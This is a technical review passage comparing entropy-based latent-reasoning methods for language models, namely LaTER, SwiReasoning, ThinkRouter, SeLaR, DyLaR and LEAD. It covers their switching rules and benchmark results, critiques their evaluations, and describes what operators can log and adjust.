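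next input = Wₐ·h, where Wₐ ≈ W_out†·W_in

W_in holds the input embeddings, W_out is the output head and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that don't have one. Wₐ is the matrix that most closely maps each token's entry in the output head to the same token's input embedding. Computing it requires only the existing weights, so the basic version needs no training.

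At each latent step s, the software also converts the hidden state into token probabilities, and records their entropy Hₛ and the likeliest token ŷₛ. Li and colleagues call ŷₛ a probe token. The model never receives it as input. The exit equation is

switch(s) = 1 if Hₛ > τ or ŷₛ is in T_stop, and 0 otherwise

where T_stop contains the model's own markers for the end of its thinking, of its turn or of the text. Li and colleagues set τ to 7. With entropies of 2.1, 3.4, 5.2 and 7.3, the model would switch to text after the fourth step, or earlier if a stop marker became the likeliest token. One step is enough, whereas Cold Stop needs an unbroken run.

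The stop markers are a plausible signal because the probe tokens change during the latent phase. Early on they are often empty strings or line breaks, and later they are often stop markers. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the latent states are approaching what the model would treat as an ending, even though no text has led up to it.

### Adaptive and fixed exits

Li and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed number of latent steps. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-14B scored 70.0% with ordinary text. The best fixed lengths, around 50 to 60 steps, reached 63.3%, and accuracy fell when the latent phase ran longer. The adaptive exit scored 73.3%, which is three more problems out of 30 than the best fixed length and one more than text. They ran each setting several times but with a fixed random seed, so the repeats show little about chance variation. They also tested different thresholds on AIME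 2025 itself, so the chosen threshold may fit that benchmark unusually well.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-14B on seven benchmarks, with average length in brackets. The lengths include latent steps.

| Benchmark | Text | LaTER without training | Text after fine-tuning | Trained LaTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% (15,730) | 73.3% (10,661) | 73.3% (12,687) | 80.0% (10,575) |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% (3,472) | 97.2% (2,887) | 94.0% (3,014) | 96.4% (2,541) |
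| GSM8K | 92.7% (879) | 93.2% (649) | 94.1% (743) | 94.8% (644) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.3% (631) | 96.5% (533) | 95.5% (578) | 96.7% (434) |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 62.6% (6,301) | 60.6% (4,445) | 61.1% (5,885) | 63.1% (3,885) |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 90.8% (2,427) | 90.8% (1,790) | 90.2% (2,071) | 92.2% (1,776) |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 82.0% (2,144) | 79.6% (1,760) | 78.0% (1,817) | 82.8% (1,717) |

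Without training, LaTER shortened Qwen3-14B's output on every benchmark, including by 32% on AIME 2025 and 17% on MATH-500. Scores fell by 2.0 points on GPQA and 2.4 on MBPP+. Li and colleagues found that the model did best after about 40 to 50 latent steps, which are a very small part of the total. Nearly all the saving on AIME 2025 therefore comes from shorter written reasoning, and the output still contains more than 10,000 tokens of text.

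The other two models did worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost accuracy on four of the seven benchmarks, including a drop from 33.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. OLMo3-32B-Think fell from 97.6% to 93.6% on MATH-500, the benchmark on which Qwen3-14B gained most. Overall, the training-free version shortened reasoning fairly reliably but did not reliably improve accuracy. Across all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, total length fell in 19, while accuracy rose in nine, fell in nine and stayed the same in three.

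### Why one rule exits on low entropy and the other on high entropy

Cold Stop ends the reasoning and makes the model answer, so a model that is still uncertain should continue. LaTER's rule instead switches the model to written reasoning, with most of the reasoning still to come, so an uncertain model can use the written phase to settle what the latent phase left open.

The latent phases also fail in different ways. A model fed soft embeddings can fall into a loop, where each token is almost certain and entropy is close to zero. In LaTER, average entropy tends to rise during the latent phase, and the risk is that this phase runs too long and replaces steps the model should have checked in writing. In ordinary text, by contrast, entropy is often high at the start of a sentence and falls as grammar and the preceding words narrow the choices. Li and colleagues interpret the rise in latent mode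 as a broader search, free of those constraints.

A less favourable explanation is that high entropy means the latent states have drifted away from anything the output head can decode. An entropy of 7 nats corresponds to about 1,100 equally likely tokens, far more than a handful of competing plans would account for. The model often reaches stop markers, which is evidence against pure drift but doesn't show that high entropy reflects useful exploration. Switching to text is sensible under either explanation.

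Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good latent state. Qwen3-14B, reasoning in ordinary text, solved an AIME 2025 problem about counting the ways to fill three rows of a Sudoku grid. With LaTER, entropy never exceeded 1.6 during the latent phase, and a stop marker triggered the exit. The model then wrote that the first two blocks fully determined the third, so it left out a factor of 216 and got the wrong answer.

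Entropy also varies in scale by more than a factor of ten between problems, and it peaks early in some and just before the end in others. A threshold of 7 can therefore be too low for one problem and too high for another. Li and colleagues suggest using the trend over several steps as well as the latest value, but they replaced the threshold in the trained version.

### Training LaTER to stop

The trained version learns a projection from hidden states to inputs and marks the latent span with two boundary tokens. For each training example, a stronger model wrote a short outline of the solution, followed by a shortened derivation. The target number of latent steps was about half the number of tokens in the outline, and it averaged 41 across 69,745 examples.

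An additional loss teaches the model when to close the span. Before the target step, it penalizes any structural token, such as a stop marker, that scores higher than the best ordinary token. If the closing token scores 5 and the best ordinary token scores 4, the penalty is 1. A second term trains the closing token to be likely at the target step and unlikely before it. The loss has a small weight, which shrinks further whenever the model predicts text worse than its recent average.

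The trained model scored 80.0% on AIME 2025 and beat ordinary text reasoning on all seven benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the same derivations without a latent phase gave 73.3%, so better training data alone don't explain the gain, although the remaining difference is only two problems. On MATH-500, the training-free version was slightly better. The target lengths are also a weak point, because the length of an outline is only a proxy for the number of latent steps a particular problem needs. Li and colleagues scaled the targets to match the 40 to 50 steps that had worked best without training, which supports the overall range.

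### What a log shows and what an operator can set

Soft Thinking's software can log the top tokens and their probabilities at every latent step. It stores the most likely token as the output, so the latent phase reads like ordinary reasoning. On a multiplication problem, for example, the log contains a readable solution of 96 tokens. If the model mostly follows the most likely token, this record is a reasonable guide to what influenced the next step, though it doesn't show when the other tokens in the mixture mattered.

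A reader can't tell from the text alone why latent reasoning ended, because when Cold Stop fires, the code overwrites the latest token with the same end-of-thinking token that the model would otherwise produce itself. An operator who stores the entropies can check whether a run of k low values preceded that token. The operator sets τ, k and the number of tokens in each mixture, and can disable Cold Stop with τ = 0 or turn off soft embeddings. The same settings can give different results on different hardware because of small differences in numerical precision.

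LaTER's latent phase is harder to read, because the probe tokens are often blank and the model doesn't use them as input. An operator can log the number of latent steps, the entropy and probe token at each step, and which of the two conditions ended the phase. The written reasoning that follows is long enough to expose some errors, as in the Sudoku problem, but it doesn't show whether an error began in the latent phase.

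In the training-free version, the operator can change the entropy threshold τ, edit the list of stop markers, or replace the rule with a fixed number of latent steps. Setting that number to zero gives ordinary text. A lower τ generally makes the model start writing sooner. The trained version has no such threshold. An operator could still cap the latent steps, but changing when the model itself tends to end the latent span would require new training targets.

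## SwiReasoning: switching back and forth as entropy rises and falls

SwiReasoning, a training-free method by Shi and colleagues, can switch between latent and text reasoning dozens of times while a model solves one problem. Soft Thinking and LaTER don't return to latent reasoning after leaving it. SwiReasoning's latent steps are soft embeddings, as in Soft Thinking. The model enters latent mode when its uncertainty rises and returns to text when uncertainty falls. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule to models that also take images as input.

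SwiReasoning compares the current entropy with an earlier value from the same run instead of with a fixed threshold. This avoids the difficulty Li and colleagues had in fitting one threshold to every problem.

### The switching rule

A block is the run of steps between two switches. The entropy at the block's first step becomes the reference, H̄, and stays fixed until the next switch. At each step t, the software compares the entropy Hₜ with the reference:

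- In latent mode, switch to text if Hₜ < H̄.
- In text mode, switch to latent reasoning if Hₜ > H̄ and the model has completed at least W steps since it switched to text.

The model starts in latent mode, which has no minimum stay. In text mode, Shi and colleagues set the window W to 512 steps. Here is an invented sequence with W = 3:

| Step | Entropy | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Starts in latent mode and sets the reference |
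| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Stays latent |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2, then 0.9 | Switches to text |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Stays in text, because it is too early to switch |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Stays in text |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Stays in text |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.9, then 1.0 | Switches to latent mode |

The dip to 0.7 at step 5 doesn't lower the reference, so at step 7 the software compares 1.0 with 0.9. Although Shi and colleagues describe the rule as following entropy trends, it uses only the current entropy and the entropy at the start of the block, so one unusual first step can affect the whole block.

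Shi and colleagues set different minimum stays for the two modes because they see the modes as working differently. They argue that latent reasoning explores several possibilities, and that once the model has become more confident, further latent steps may add noise that misleads it. Text reasoning builds up a single line of argument, which takes time. Without a minimum stay, a brief rise in entropy could interrupt that argument and make the model switch back and forth.

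### How long the blocks last

After a switch to text, the reference is the low entropy that caused the switch. Text contains many small choices of wording, so a token with higher entropy will probably appear soon after the 512 steps end. After a switch to latent mode, the reference is the higher entropy that caused that switch, and the block ends at the first step with lower entropy. Fu and Luo (2026) found in *SeLaR* that most of Qwen3-8B's reasoning steps have low entropy, so latent blocks should often be very short.

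The switch counts support this. On the AIME 2024 and 2025 exams, the median number of switches per problem ranged from 44 to 69, and the highest count was 151. A run could last at most 38,912 steps. A run with 151 switches contains 75 complete text blocks of at least 513 steps each (the switching step and 512 more), for a total of at least 38,475 steps. That leaves at most 437 steps, about 1.1% of the run, for 76 latent blocks, an average of fewer than six steps each.

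Shi and colleagues take the higher switch counts on harder benchmarks as evidence that the method adapts to difficulty. A simpler explanation is that harder problems need longer solutions, which contain more 512-step windows. Qwen3-8B averaged 12,491 steps on AIME 2024, enough for about 24 windows and 48 switches, which is within the range of medians. With this window, SwiReasoning seems to switch mostly on a fixed schedule, inserting a few latent steps after every 512 steps of text.

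The SwiReasoning paper also reports that Qwen3-8B's average entropy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 0.444 in latent mode and 0.213 in text mode, and that its most likely candidate tokens were less similar to one another in latent mode. The paper interprets this as broader exploration. But the model switches to latent mode when entropy is high and back to text when it is low, so entropy would differ between the modes even if latent reasoning had no effect on the model.

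### Blending in the thinking markers

When SwiReasoning switches, it mixes the embeddings of the model's start-of-thinking and end-of-thinking markers into the input:

first latent step: α·ẽ + (1 − α)·e(start marker)

first text step: β·ẽ + (1 − β)·e(end marker)

Here ẽ is the soft embedding, so the first step of a text block still uses a latent input, and sampled tokens begin one step later. In the example above, only steps 4, 5 and 6 produce tokens a person can read.

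The markers' influence fades over the run. At step t of a maximum T, β = β₀ + (1 − β₀)·t/T, and α follows the same formula, starting from α₀. Shi and colleagues set β₀ to 0.7, so the end marker contributes 30% of the blend at the start of a run and 22.5% a quarter of the way through. Users adjust α₀ to the task, and setting it to 1 turns off blending on entry to latent mode.

Using the end marker as a signal here is risky because the model is supposed to continue reasoning in text. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 62.9% over five benchmarks with β₀ = 0.7, but at most 40.9% with β₀ = 0.2 or lower. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to interference with the model's choice of when to stop thinking. Turning off blending lowered the average score on GSM8K and MATH-500 by only 0.6 points.

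### The cap on switches

Even with this rule, a model can go on reasoning long after it could have answered. SwiReasoning can therefore limit the number of switches from latent reasoning to text. If C is the number completed so far and C_max is the cap, the software intervenes in two ways:

1. At each switch to text with C between half of C_max and C_max, it inserts the end-of-thinking token. This encourages the model to answer but doesn't force it to.
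2. At the first switch to text beyond C_max, it inserts the end-of-thinking token followed by "The final answer is", and allows only a limited number of further tokens.

With C_max = 8, the fourth to eighth switches to text encourage the model to answer, and the ninth forces it to. Because each text block lasts at least 513 steps, the cap also roughly limits output length. The model is first encouraged to answer after three complete text blocks, or at least 1,539 steps. With this cap, Qwen3-1.7B's output on MATH-500 averaged 2,222 tokens, including the answer.

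A tighter cap shortens the output but lowers accuracy, as these results for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 show:

| C_max | 4 | 8 | 20 | 32 | 44 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 93.0% |
| Average length | 1,189 | 2,222 | 3,597 | 4,186 | 4,602 | 4,924 |

Shi and colleagues also varied when the first kind of intervention begins. With C_max = 20, starting it at a quarter of the cap instead of half lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 84.0% and cut the average length to 2,788 tokens. Starting at three quarters raised accuracy to 88.8% but used an average of 3,943 tokens.

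### Accuracy without a cap

Shi and colleagues tested four open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on 11 benchmarks. They ran all four on five mathematics and science benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | SwiReasoning | Gain over text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.20% | 58.13% | 62.88% | 2.68 |
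| Qwen3-8B | 78.91% | 77.45% | 80.94% | 2.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.38% | 80.23% | 84.30% | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.46% | 51.52% | 61.26% | 1.80 |

Shi and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B on the other six benchmarks. Its average gain was 3.1 points on the four programming benchmarks and 1.9 on the two question-answering benchmarks. Their overall range of 1.8 to 3.1 points therefore combines averages over different models and subjects. Their conference abstract gives an earlier range of 1.5 to 2.8 points, for mathematics and science only. The largest gain on any set of problems was 18.2 points, on hard programming-contest problems, where SwiReasoning solved 27 of 44, compared with 19 for sampled text.

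On AIME, the gains ranged from 1.25 to 5 points. Shi and colleagues ran each method eight times on the 30 problems in each exam, giving 240 attempts, so these gains amount to between 3 and 12 more correct attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be roughly 4 points, and none of the gains would be clearly distinguishable from chance. But repeated attempts at the same problem aren't independent, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. This makes the comparison on these 30 problems more precise than that calculation suggests, though 30 problems are still too few to predict performance on others with much confidence.

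A bigger concern is that Shi and colleagues chose α₀ separately for each model and benchmark, apparently using the benchmark's own results. For Qwen3-1.7B, they tried 11 values from 0 to 1. The 62.88% in the table averages the best score on each benchmark, and those scores came from different values of α₀. Using the best single value, α₀ = 1, for every benchmark gives an average of 61.85%, which reduces the gain over text from 2.68 points to 1.65. The mean over all 11 values was 60.7%, only half a point above text, and three values scored below it.

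Fu and Luo tested SwiReasoning again with its official code and published settings:

| Model | Sampled text | SwiReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.96% | 57.94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.68% | 76.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.76% | 59.28% |

SwiReasoning did worse than text on both Qwen3 models. However, every AIME score in these tests is a multiple of 3.33%, which suggests that Fu and Luo ran each exam only once. For Qwen3-8B, five fewer correct answers on AIME 2024 account for the whole deficit. Fu and Luo were also comparing SwiReasoning with their own method. Together with the tuning of α₀, their results make an improvement of about two points doubtful, but they don't show that SwiReasoning is worse than text.

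### Efficiency under limited budgets

Shi and colleagues define efficiency as accuracy divided by the number of generated tokens, relative to text at its best:

E(ℓ) = (accuracy with ℓ tokens / ℓ) / (text's best accuracy / tokens text used to reach it)

For example, Qwen3-8B's best GSM8K score with sampled text was 95.60%, with an average of 2,138 tokens. With a tight cap, SwiReasoning scored 92.19% with 301 tokens, an efficiency of 6.8. To get an average gain, Shi and colleagues plot efficiency against token budget for both methods and divide the area between the curves by the area under the curve for text. The average gains were between 57% and 79% for the three models of up to 8 billion parameters.

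The metric divides by length, so a method can score well with short answers that are often wrong. On GSM8K, a method that was right only 40% of the time after 300 tokens would have an efficiency of 3.0.

The comparison also depends heavily on SwiReasoning's cap, which forces the model to answer. Ordinary text generation stopped at its token limit, often before the model had answered. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, Qwen3-8B scored 0% with ordinary text at a limit of 1,024 tokens, although random guessing would score about 25%. With SwiReasoning, it scored 39.4% using an average of 867 tokens.

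To test how much the latent steps contributed, Shi and colleagues turned off latent mode but kept the cap. The next table shows their results for Qwen3-1.7B, alongside their scores for ordinary text with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Average lengths are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Text stopped at the limit | Cap without latent mode | Full SwiReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.6% (967) | 85.4% (816) | 86.8% (816) |
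| MATH-500 | 25.6% (1,022) | 68.6% (1,207) | 72.4% (1,189) |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.0% (1,024) | 26.3% (1,032) | 29.8% (933) |
| AIME 2024 | 1.3% (1,024) | 2.5% (835) | 5.8% (812) |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1% (1,024) | 0.4% (791) | 4.6% (787) |
| Average | 15.9% | 36.6% | 39.9% |

The cap accounts for about 21 of the 24 points gained and latent mode for about three, so Shi and colleagues are right that the cap doesn't explain the whole improvement. Turning off latent mode presumably also removed the blended thinking markers, which are used only at switches, so those three points may not come entirely from the soft embeddings.

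The savings also depend on accepting lower accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B with SwiReasoning reached 80% accuracy 2.17 times as fast as with text reasoning, and 90% accuracy 1.36 times as fast. Without a cap, its output was 3% to 8% longer than with text reasoning on all five mathematics and science benchmarks. In Fu and Luo's run on AIME 2024, SwiReasoning's correct solutions were 19.9% shorter than those from text reasoning, but it solved fewer problems. Counting the tokens spent on wrong answers, it used 33.2% more tokens per correct answer.

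### Testing the window

For Qwen3-1.7B, a window of 512 steps gave the best average over the five benchmarks, 62.88%. Windows of 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 steps gave between 60.98% and 61.74%. The difference may be partly due to tuning, because the scores for 512 are the ones Shi and colleagues got by choosing the best α₀ for each benchmark. The other windows might have done better with different α₀ values.

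A second test used only GSM8K and MATH-500, on which ordinary text averaged 91.2%. SwiReasoning averaged 89.1% with no window, which supports the claim that rapid switching does harm. It averaged 89.7% to 90.9% with equal windows in both modes, and 90.3% to 91.9% with a window only in text mode. Only the 512-step window beat ordinary text. Shi and colleagues conclude that the unequal design is better. However, the equal windows were only 2 to 32 steps long and the unequal ones were 64 to 1,024, so the test can't separate the effect of unequal windows from that of longer stays in text.

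### What an operator can recompute and limit

The switching rule depends only on entropy and a few known settings, so an operator with a log of the entropy at every step can work out the reference value, mode and switch count, and check that the software switched when it should have. The log also needs to mark the tokens inserted by the cap, because the switching rule doesn't run on those steps. The operator can repeat the calculation with a different window to find the first switch that would have changed. After that point the log is no longer reliable, because the model would have received different inputs and produced different entropies. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) uses similarly marked high-entropy spans as training labels for SWITCH.

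Entropy alone doesn't show what the alternatives were, because a choice between synonyms can raise it as much as a choice between incompatible plans. As with Soft Thinking, an operator can also store the most likely tokens at each latent step, which may be a fair guide to what influences the next step. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found that the middle layers of QwQ-32B treated soft embeddings from Soft Thinking almost exactly like single tokens. This may be less true of SwiReasoning, which enters latent mode when the model is less certain and the mixture of tokens is more even.

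One failure that Shi and colleagues describe shows how hard it is to trace an error to a latent block. The problem asks for the shortest path a gecko can take between two walls of a room if it walks only on the walls and ceiling. The model correctly decided to unfold the room into a flat surface, but then calculated a path that broke the walls-and-ceiling restriction and answered 4√13 feet instead of 2√113. Shi and colleagues suggest that latent reasoning blurred the restriction. The wrong calculation appears in the text, but nothing there shows that a latent step caused it, and they don't report whether the model solves the problem with latent mode off.

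Several settings affect how much latent reasoning takes place:

- **The window.** A larger W makes the model stay in text for longer before it can return to latent mode. If W exceeds the maximum output length, only the opening latent block remains.
- **The switch cap.** A lower C_max ends the reasoning sooner, including the text. It limits the number of latent blocks but not their length.
- **The mode itself.** An operator can turn off latent reasoning and keep the cap, as Shi and colleagues did in their test.

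The published rule sets no maximum length for a latent block. If the entropy at the first step is close to zero, the model stays in latent mode until entropy falls even lower, which could take many steps.

*CopT* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose first author also led the work on SwiReasoning, suggests that soft embeddings can be useful while all the reasoning stays readable. The model first drafts an answer in text. The software then replaces the draft's tokens with soft embeddings and checks whether the same answer is still likely under the model. If the answer becomes too much less likely, the model reasons further in ordinary text. With Qwen3-8B, CopT scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, the same as SwiReasoning, and 70.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for SwiReasoning. Its output was about 8% shorter.

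## ThinkRouter: the opposite rule, and what the conflict shows

SwiReasoning moves to latent reasoning when the model's uncertainty rises. ThinkRouter, another training-free method, does the reverse. The model writes text when it is uncertain and takes latent steps when it is confident. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *THINKROUTER*, apply the rule separately at every step of the model's thinking, using the maximum probability p_max and a threshold τ:

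- If p_max < τ, sample a token and feed in its embedding.
- If p_max ≥ τ, feed in a soft embedding of up to ten of the likeliest tokens.

Neither mode has a minimum length, and there is no limit on the number of switches. Thinking ends when the model produces its end-of-thinking token, or when Soft Thinking's Cold Stop rule detects 256 steps in a row in which the model is nearly certain of the next token.

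The two rules give opposite results for both distributions from the first section. A rule that uses latent reasoning when entropy is above 0.5 nats sends A (1.03 nats) to latent reasoning and B (0.23 nats) to text. ThinkRouter with τ = 0.7 sends A to text, because its maximum probability of 0.5 is below the threshold, and B to latent reasoning, because its maximum probability of 0.95 is above it.

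### The evidence behind the rule

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for their rule, but a measurement supports only one of them. They ran Soft Thinking with Qwen3-8B and with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond and on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. They counted the steps at which p_max fell below a given level. In most cases, these low-confidence steps made up a smaller share of the steps in runs that ended in wrong answers than in runs that ended in right ones. The difference was clearest for levels between 0.4 and 0.9.

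The other reason is a conjecture. When several tokens have similar probabilities, they may belong to incompatible lines of reasoning, and their average may be a poor input. Xu and colleagues suggest that noise from these averages builds up and eventually makes the model confident in a wrong answer. They didn't measure the noise or test whether it causes overconfidence. The confidence measurements could even support the opposite rule, because under Soft Thinking every low-confidence step feeds in a mixture of competing tokens, and the runs that ended in right answers had a larger share of these steps.

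Repetition may account for part of the pattern. Cold Stop ended 20.4% of Qwen3-8B's Soft Thinking runs on GPQA Diamond, so each of those runs finished with at least 256 nearly certain steps. If most of those runs gave wrong answers, they would lower the share of low-confidence steps among wrong answers, though 256 steps is only about 3% of an average run. Cold Stop never ended a run on gpt-oss-20b, so such runs can't explain the pattern there. With ThinkRouter, Cold Stop ended only 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's GPQA runs. Sampled tokens may therefore help by breaking loops, whether or not the noise conjecture is right.

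### Results and baselines

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b on five benchmarks, which were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. For each combination of model and benchmark, they tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 on 10 randomly chosen problems, then ran the best one on the remaining problems with three random seeds. As a control, they used random routing, which chooses between a sampled token and a soft embedding by coin flip at every step.

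The table shows average accuracy on the two AIME exams and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Sampled text | Greedy text | Soft Thinking | Random routing | ThinkRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.71% | 41.76% | 47.20% | 47.55% | 56.42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.13% | 76.32% | 74.31% | 76.43% | 80.50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.89% | 72.48% | 80.96% | 81.73% | 84.92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.95% | 72.28% | 70.08% | 79.53% | 83.88% |

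ThinkRouter beat sampled text by 11.0 to 19.7 points, and its output was 6.3% to 15.55% shorter. Its largest reduction in length was on gpt-oss-20b, where random routing shortened output by 28% and Soft Thinking by 50%. The reported gains over Soft Thinking are 5.63 to 13.80 points, but the 5.63 seems to be a mistake. It depends on an average of 86.58% for Qwen3-32B, while the three scores behind that average (91.67%, 86.67% and 76.42%) give 84.92%, which reduces the smallest gain to 3.96 points.

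On all four models, random routing scored between Soft Thinking and ThinkRouter and achieved more than half of ThinkRouter's gain over sampled text, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which steps were latent. Random routing is an imperfect control, because a coin flip makes about half the steps latent and ThinkRouter probably makes many more latent at most thresholds. On the two programming benchmarks, ThinkRouter's average gains over sampled text were only about 1 to 2.3 points. Greedy text and random routing both scored slightly higher than ThinkRouter on those benchmarks with Qwen3-32B.

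Setting aside 10 problems left only 20 in each AIME exam. The average weights the three benchmarks equally, so these 40 problems account for two-thirds of it. Qwen3-1.7B's 19.7-point gain came partly from 31 more correct attempts out of 120 on AIME. On the 188 remaining GPQA questions, the four models gained between 7.5 and 15.8 points. The thresholds also look unstable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the search gave 0.4 for AIME 2024 and 0.9 for AIME 2025, although the exams are similar.

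Scores published elsewhere for the same Qwen3 models are similar for sampled text but very different for Soft Thinking. Fu and Luo tested the two smaller models and took the 32B scores from Shi and colleagues. On the same three benchmarks, the averages are:

| Model | Text, Xu and colleagues | Text, elsewhere | Soft Thinking, Xu and colleagues | Soft Thinking, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.71% | 40.91% | 47.20% | 35.72% |
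| Qwen3-8B | 69.13% | 68.32% | 74.31% | 64.75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.89% | 72.89% | 80.96% | 69.33% |

Soft Thinking beat sampled text by 5 to 10 points in Xu and colleagues' tests and lost to it by 4 to 5 points elsewhere. The missing AIME problems and the small number of runs could explain some of this difference, but it has the same sign for all three models. ThinkRouter and random routing run on Soft Thinking's code, so whatever raised Soft Thinking's scores in Xu and colleagues' tests may have raised theirs too.

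The HumanEval baselines are also odd because they fall as the models get larger. Sampled text scored 78.6% with the 1.7B model, 76.2% with the 8B and 67.3% with the 32B. On MBPP, the scores rose with size, as expected, from 74.2% to 94.1% to 95.1%. The HumanEval scoring may have failed to count some correct programs.

### Methods that go latent when uncertain

Three other training-free methods use latent steps when the model is uncertain, as SwiReasoning does.

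At each step, Fu and Luo's method, SeLaR, takes the three most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and computes the entropy. It then divides the entropy by log 3 to get a value H̄ between 0 and 1. The step is latent if H̄ exceeds a threshold, which Fu and Luo set between 0.4 and 0.7 depending on the benchmark. H̄ is 0.94 for distribution A, so the step is latent, and 0.21 for B, so the model writes text. About 10% of Qwen3-8B's steps were latent.

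SeLaR then pushes the soft embedding ẽ away from the embedding of the likeliest token, v*:

latent input = ẽ + H̄·(ẽ − e(v*))

For A this gives (0.3, 0.3) + 0.94·(−0.7, 0.3), or about (−0.36, 0.58). Mixing the three tokens with weights of 0.03, 0.58 and 0.39 gives the same vector, so the push almost removes the token the model considered most likely. Fu and Luo designed the push to preserve alternatives. They examined 200 uncertain steps from ten AIME 2025 problems, comparing the model's top ten predictions in its later layers with those it made after a single token. Without the push, the overlap was about 73% when that single token was the most likely one and 40% when it was the second most likely. With the push, the overlaps were about 55% and 60%.

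SeLaR beat sampled text by an average of 0.75, 3.88 and 2.45 points across five benchmarks on Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 32B, respectively. However, Fu and Luo chose the threshold for each benchmark using scores on that same benchmark. With a threshold of 0.5 on every benchmark, the average gain on Qwen3-8B was 1.2 points.

*Beyond Tokens*, by Lv, Wang and colleagues, describes DyLaR, a method that uses latent reasoning when entropy is at least 0.1 nats. DyLaR starts from a soft embedding, subtracts it from the hidden state, and passes the remainder through the output head to make another soft embedding. It adds a weighted copy of that embedding to the input, then repeats the process once on what is left. This is meant to recover information that an average of tokens can't express.

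On four knowledge benchmarks, DyLaR beat text reasoning by 3.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0 points with Qwen2.5-7B. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the gains were 2.1 and 1.7 points, respectively. DyLaR's reasoning was also 9% to 18% shorter on average. The models seem to have had a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens, which text reasoning nearly reached on several benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from finishing within the limit.

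**LEAD**, a method from *Thinking in Uncertainty* for models that take images, closely follows SwiReasoning's rule, with at most five switches by default. Each time it enters latent mode, it also mixes in a visual anchor with a weight of 0.4. The anchor is the average embedding of the model's special image tokens and is meant to direct the model back to the picture. With R1-Onevision-7B, accuracy on the image-understanding benchmark VStar rose from 66.5% to 71.2%, and the score on MMHalu, a hallucination benchmark scored from 0 to 6, rose from 3.52 to 3.80. Average gains were 2.0 points in mathematics and 3.2 in science.

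LEAD targets uncertain steps because words such as "because", "however" and "wait" tended to have high entropy, and hallucinations often followed them. ThinkRouter's text steps also fell largely on transition words, such as "but" and "alternatively", as well as on words like "verify" and mathematical symbols. LEAD therefore uses latent reasoning at many of the same points where ThinkRouter uses text.

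### Why the rules disagree

The results conflict less than the rules do, because SeLaR, DyLaR and LEAD all modify the soft embedding. Each was also tested with plain soft embeddings:

| Method and test | Text | Plain soft embeddings | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLaR, Qwen3-8B, five benchmarks | 79.68% | 75.74% | 83.56% |
| DyLaR, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 68.00% | 68.34% | 70.40% |
| DyLaR, Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 28.35% | 29.63% | 36.14% |
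| LEAD, R1-Onevision-7B, VStar | 66.5% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| LEAD, Vision-R1-7B, VStar | 78.5% | 79.1% | 81.7% |

Plain mixtures at uncertain steps helped a little in four tests and hurt in one, which fits ThinkRouter's claim that these mixtures are poor inputs. The larger gains came from the push, the added remainder and the visual anchor, which ThinkRouter didn't test.

ThinkRouter's latent steps may barely differ from text. A soft embedding at high confidence is close to a single token's embedding, and Wu and colleagues found that the model's predictions follow the dominant token anyway. For Qwen3, the software keeps only the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability before it mixes them. When one token has more than 95%, only that token remains, and the "soft" embedding is its ordinary embedding. With τ = 0.7, the software therefore mixes tokens only when p_max is between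 0.7 and about 0.95. The settings for gpt-oss-20b have no such cut-off.

On Qwen3, then, ThinkRouter is close to a text method that takes the most likely token when the model is confident and samples when it isn't. It avoids the occasional odd tokens that sampling produces when the model is nearly sure, and it adds randomness that Soft Thinking lacks when several tokens are plausible. Either change could raise accuracy without any benefit from latent reasoning. Results on Qwen3-8B partly support this, since greedy text equalled ThinkRouter on AIME 2024 and beat it by 1.7 points on AIME 2025, though it scored 14 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

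The thresholds also make the conflict less clear. Xu and colleagues used τ = 0.4 in four of their 20 combinations of model and benchmark. At that setting, ThinkRouter makes both A and B latent. DyLaR does the same with its threshold of 0.1 nats, although the two rules are opposites.

The methods also stop differently. ThinkRouter uses Cold Stop, LEAD makes the model answer after too many switches, and SeLaR lets the model finish on its own. DyLaR's tests used ordinary instruction-tuned models with short outputs, while ThinkRouter's used models that reason for thousands of tokens.

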